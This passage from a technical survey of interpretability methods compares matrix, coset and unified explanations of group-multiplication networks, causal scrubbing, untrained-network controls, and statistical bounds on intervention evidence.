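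Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If she does this by judging each pair and comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. This prediction assumes that she treats "both arrows point up" as another case of sameness without help. A map fitted by a researcher to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They also cite evidence that variables located with linear maps can help predict how a language model will handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

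This standard explains what is wrong with the lookup table for "p and q" and with the map for untrained Pythia that failed on new names. If linear maps do predict more, it is also a better reason to prefer them than convenience. But Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right class of maps to vary with the system and the task.

Their standard also doesn't guarantee a unique location. We could test the equality network on objects outside the range used in training, or train it further and check whether the old map still predicts its answers. Either test might rule out the non-linear map in the third layer. But if a network carries *left* unchanged through two layers, as the serial network carries its bit, an alignment at either layer will make the same predictions for every new input.

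## Ways to state and test a claim when several sites fit

Two explanations of a network can seem to conflict when each describes part of the same mechanism. For example, one team concluded that small networks that had learned to combine permutations multiply matrices, while another team, using the same setup, found almost no evidence of this. A third team then showed that a single description explains the main observations of both, and tested that description by using it to prove how accurate the networks are.

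### Multiplying matrices or tracking cards

The networks receive two permutations, such as shuffles of a row of cards, and have to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Shuffles form a group, which is a set of operations you can combine and undo, and mathematicians call combining two of them multiplication. The main experiments used the 120 shuffles of five cards, but the six shuffles of three cards are enough to show both explanations.

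Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed the matrix explanation. If we put the three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every shuffle becomes a rotation or reflection, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Such a set of matrices is called a representation of the group. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

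1. It looks up the matrices of the two shuffles.
2. It multiplies them.
3. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, the trace, is largest for the right answer, which leaves every card where it started.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neurons track where individual cards go. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all shuffles that move the card in one given position to another. For example, two of the six shuffles move the card in position 1 to position 3. To detect whether the combined shuffle does this, a neuron can add two numbers. The first is −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether the first shuffle moves the card to position 1, 2 or 3. The second is 2, 0 or −2, depending on whether the second shuffle fills position 3 from position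 1, 2 or 3.

| First shuffle moves the card to | Position 3 filled from 1 | Position 3 filled from 2 | Position 3 filled from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Position 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Position 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when the card ends up in position 3. The neuron outputs 0 for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is active in those cases. If either neuron is active, the network lowers the scores of the two shuffles that would have put the card in position 3. With a pair of neurons for each of the nine combinations of start and end positions, the network lowers the score of every shuffle except the right one.

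### What the evidence could separate

Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in their main network's output scores. They also recovered the matrices of the combined shuffle from the hidden neurons almost exactly. When they removed the directions that carried the larger of these matrices, the network did worse than guessing, but removing the directions for the two input matrices made no difference.

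Stander and colleagues argued that most of this evidence fits the coset explanation equally well. With three cards, it is easy to see why the output scores cannot decide the matter:

| Candidate answer | Trace | Cards in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 3 |
| One card right, the other two exchanged | 0 | 1 |
| No card right | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always one less than the number of cards in the right place, so multiplying matrices gives the same ranking of candidates as counting cards. The same relation holds for five cards with the larger of the two representations in the main network.

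Stander and colleagues also found a pattern that the matrix explanation does not predict. In 228 networks, over 99% of neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup than across all shuffles. A subgroup is a smaller group within the group, such as the shuffles that leave one card in place. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. They then tested the coset explanation with interventions, such as reversing the sign of one or both of the numbers that a neuron adds, and the results matched their predictions.

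### A combined explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, noticed that the matrices permute a small set of vectors, such as the corners of the triangle. If one side of the triangle is parallel to a line and has length 4, the corners project onto the line at −2, 0 and 2, which are the numbers that the neuron above adds. Each number is a weighted sum of matrix entries, and it is constant on a coset because it depends only on where one corner goes. Wu and colleagues prove that any neuron input with both properties has this form.

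They also describe how the neurons work together. For shuffles x and y, with y performed first, a candidate z receives the score

− sum over all pairs of corners b, b′ of [b · ρ(z)b′] × max(0, a · (b_x − b′_y)).

Here ρ(z) is the matrix of z, and a is the direction of the line. The shuffle x moves corner b_x to b, and y moves corner b′ to b′_y. If b_x and b′_y are the same corner, the combined shuffle moves b′ to b, and that pair adds no penalty. The network therefore gets the effect of matrix multiplication even though no single neuron computes an entry of the product.

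The combined explanation also accounts for an earlier finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learned one four-dimensional representation of the five-card group much more often than another of the same size. A complete set of neurons needs at least 25 members for the first representation and at least 100 for the second.

### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the best wrong answer. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. If the margin is larger than this possible difference, the real network must also be right. The minimum accuracy is valid even if the explanation is false, because a bad explanation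 only makes the possible difference larger.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would prove its exact accuracy without any explanation. A useful explanation therefore has to shorten the proof. In the combined explanation, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so the program needs to run it only once.

Across 100 five-card networks, the combined explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%, and computing the bound took about a third as long as checking every pair. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks and close to zero for most of the others. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues also could not obtain a useful bound from the matrix explanation, which does not specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

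A bound of 0% does not refute the coset explanation. That explanation leaves many of the weights unspecified, so the program has to compute the bound for the worst case. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have been needlessly pessimistic in turning it into a proof. The cases where their own explanation failed were more informative. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks departed from it, for instance by using different directions a for different neurons, although all 100 had the properties that the two earlier teams reported.

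They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets, so the coset explanation cannot be true of these networks. The interventions nevertheless had similar effects:

| Intervention | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
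|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both numbers | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one number | 0% | 0% |
| Let neurons output absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |

An intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict a different result, and here they predicted the same one. A proof of accuracy is much harder to obtain from a vague explanation than from a detailed one, but the proof covers only ordinary inputs. So two detailed explanations could both give tight bounds on accuracy and still disagree about what would happen if a variable were changed.

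### Stating what the evidence cannot separate

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose that researchers state the quantity they estimate, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that these interventions cannot separate. For example, instead of claiming that a layer "controls refusal", researchers could state how much the share of refused requests changes, on a stated set of prompts, when they replace the layer's activity with a specified alternative.

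The network with two copies of one bit shows how the equivalence class depends on the interventions. The copies, a and b, are equal on every input, so the output could be a, b, "a or b", or "a and b".

| Allowed interventions | Explanations that remain inseparable |
|---|---|
| None, or patching both copies together | All four |
| Patching a alone from 0 to 1 | "a" and "a or b"; "b" and "a and b" |
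| Patching a alone in both directions | None |

How small an equivalence class needs to be depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change the output by patching both copies can ignore the differences between the four explanations, but someone who wants to edit *a* alone cannot. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that steering may require only the subspace that contains a concept, while editing a fact requires its individual components.

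One review of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A common example was an activation patching result presented as "the circuit" for a behaviour. That judgement depends partly on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely.

Joshi and colleagues also regard claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt as the hardest to verify. This seems too pessimistic for neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any activity changed. It is still hard to decide which activity represents the variable and what to hold fixed. The proposal requires researchers to state these choices but includes no method for making them.

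The mappings in the XOR network that give the same results for the same counterfactuals also form an equivalence class. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* extends such comparisons to different models. Grouping explanations this way removes differences in location or labelling that have no consequences, but testing more counterfactuals could split a group again.

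### Swaps that should leave the output alone

Two tests can use the same interventions and still accept different hypotheses. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a hypothesis made up of an algorithm and a location in the network for each of its variables. At each location, it inserts activity from another input that gives the variable the same value. It also replaces activity that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activity from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before on average.

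Interchange interventions, the usual test of causal abstraction, also insert activity from inputs on which the variable has a different value. Suppose the hypothesis for the two-copy network is that the output is "a or b", but the network computes "a and b". Causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis because it takes a and b from inputs with the same bit, so they are always equal. An interchange intervention that changes only a from 0 to 1 exposes the mistake, because the output should change under the hypothesis but does not.

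An interchange test that covers only some of the variables can also miss an error that causal scrubbing detects. Suppose a network for hierarchical equality has two copies of *right*, and the later layers read only the second. A researcher correctly locates *left* but assigns *right* to the first copy. Swapping *left* gives perfect results because the second copy of *right* keeps its base value. Causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis because it replaces the second copy with random activity, which ruins the output. Swapping *right* at the first copy would also have revealed the mistake.

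Causal scrubbing is a good test of whether a hypothesis has left out something the network depends on, but a weak test of what would happen if a variable had a different value, because it preserves that value. Interchange interventions directly test the effect of changing the value, but with unrestricted alignment maps they can succeed for almost any algorithm.

### Untrained networks as a control

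In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and, having deliberately left out the correction for testing many places at once, found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

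Their remedy is to repeat the whole analysis, including any search for a site, on untrained copies of the network. The researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe or circuit, and calculates

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of untrained networks).

With 20 untrained networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one matches the trained network, p rises to 0.095.

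Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes that used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on untrained networks at any layer. Probes that predicted parts of speech passed only at the middle layers.

The result depends on what the researcher randomises. In a third experiment, on predicting the locations of places from their names, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings already contained some geographical information, so this control tested whether the later layers added more. In the trained model, they had added more by the final layers.

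Méloux and colleagues call beating an untrained network a "very low bar". It would reject the non-linear alignment maps that worked equally well before training, but several sites in a trained network could all pass. They therefore also propose a more general approach that treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher specifies a distribution of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation to consider, and a measure of error. The best explanation e minimises

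L(e) = average error of e's answers over the questions.

The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. In the hand-built XOR network, the only-one and OR-and-NAND explanations both have zero error on questions about ordinary inputs, but a question about an intervention can favour either one, depending on the layer. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each question. If a tie remains, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the plausible explanations.

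### Error bounds for intervention scores

A high score can also be a matter of luck, especially if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop when they look good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within

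√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.03. A version of the bound that remains valid however often the researcher checks the results is wider, at 0.07. A more efficient version, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduced this to about 0.005 for circuits in GPT-2.

Asiaee used the efficient version to test circuits of different sizes on the IOI task. Each test restored the circuit's activity in a corrupted run and measured how much of the original preference for the right name returned. A circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4% on average, and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Asiaee needed 110 tests to certify that the smaller circuit recovered at least 90%, and 102 tests for the larger one. Both certificates are correct, so we cannot use them to decide which circuit to call the mechanism.

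The score also caps recovery at 100%, so it would hide the overshooting of learned directions that a comparison with whole-state patching reveals.

A certificate applies only to the interventions it specifies. In a second experiment, Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits, replaced the activity of some units in both versions with activity from another image, and checked whether the two responded alike. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time, but at 50% it agreed only 68.9% of the time. Asiaee acknowledges that the method can estimate a score but cannot establish that an explanation has captured the right causal structure.

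### Choosing the site in advance

Searching many sites for the best score also makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with a 5% chance of a false positive each, about seven will seem to matter even if none does. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, so each head would be tested at a level of about 0.035%.

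A researcher can avoid this correction by choosing the site before seeing any intervention results. For example, they could use a probe to select a layer on one set of prompts, then test that layer with a single patching experiment on another set. Choosing the site first also prevents a method such as DAS from optimizing it to produce the desired output. However, a successful test doesn't show that other sites would have failed, and a failed test may only mean that the probe led to a poor choice of layer.

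### Claims that no amount of data can settle

More data cannot resolve every disagreement. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate whether an experiment can establish a claim at all, and how many trials it would need. They consider all the mechanisms for which the claim is false and find the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real network. The information distance D* measures how much evidence each trial provides against that mechanism, on average, if the researcher chooses the trials as well as possible. Establishing the claim with an error probability of at most α then takes an average of at least

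ln(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 0.05, this is about 30 trials if D* is 0.1 and 3,000 if D* is 0.001. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is the case for the claim that the two-copy network contains an OR gate if researchers can only patch both copies together, because an AND gate would give identical results.

He and colleagues constructed two networks that respond identically to every input after a fixed delay, although only one has feedback connections. Observing inputs and outputs at that delay could never distinguish them, but recording just one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

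He and colleagues also applied their method to circuit size, which they defined as the smallest number of components for which swapping their activity makes the output follow the source input more often than some threshold. The number of trials needed to establish that a circuit of a given size exists grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best circuit's success rate and the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a circuit that succeeds 91% of the time requires about 25 times as many trials as one that succeeds 95% of the time. Before running the interventions on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits and the number of trials they expected each to need. They could certify 220 of the claims.

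A claim that some circuit of three heads exists does not identify the heads, and a different set could also satisfy it. Showing that a circuit is unique requires ruling out the alternatives. He et al. did this for small circuits on the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, no single head or pair of heads was sufficient, and the smallest circuit had three. They also tested five models with the same architecture that differed only in random seed, and in each, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient. This establishes uniqueness only among pairs of whole heads, at one threshold and on one set of prompts. With a threshold of 95%, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two.
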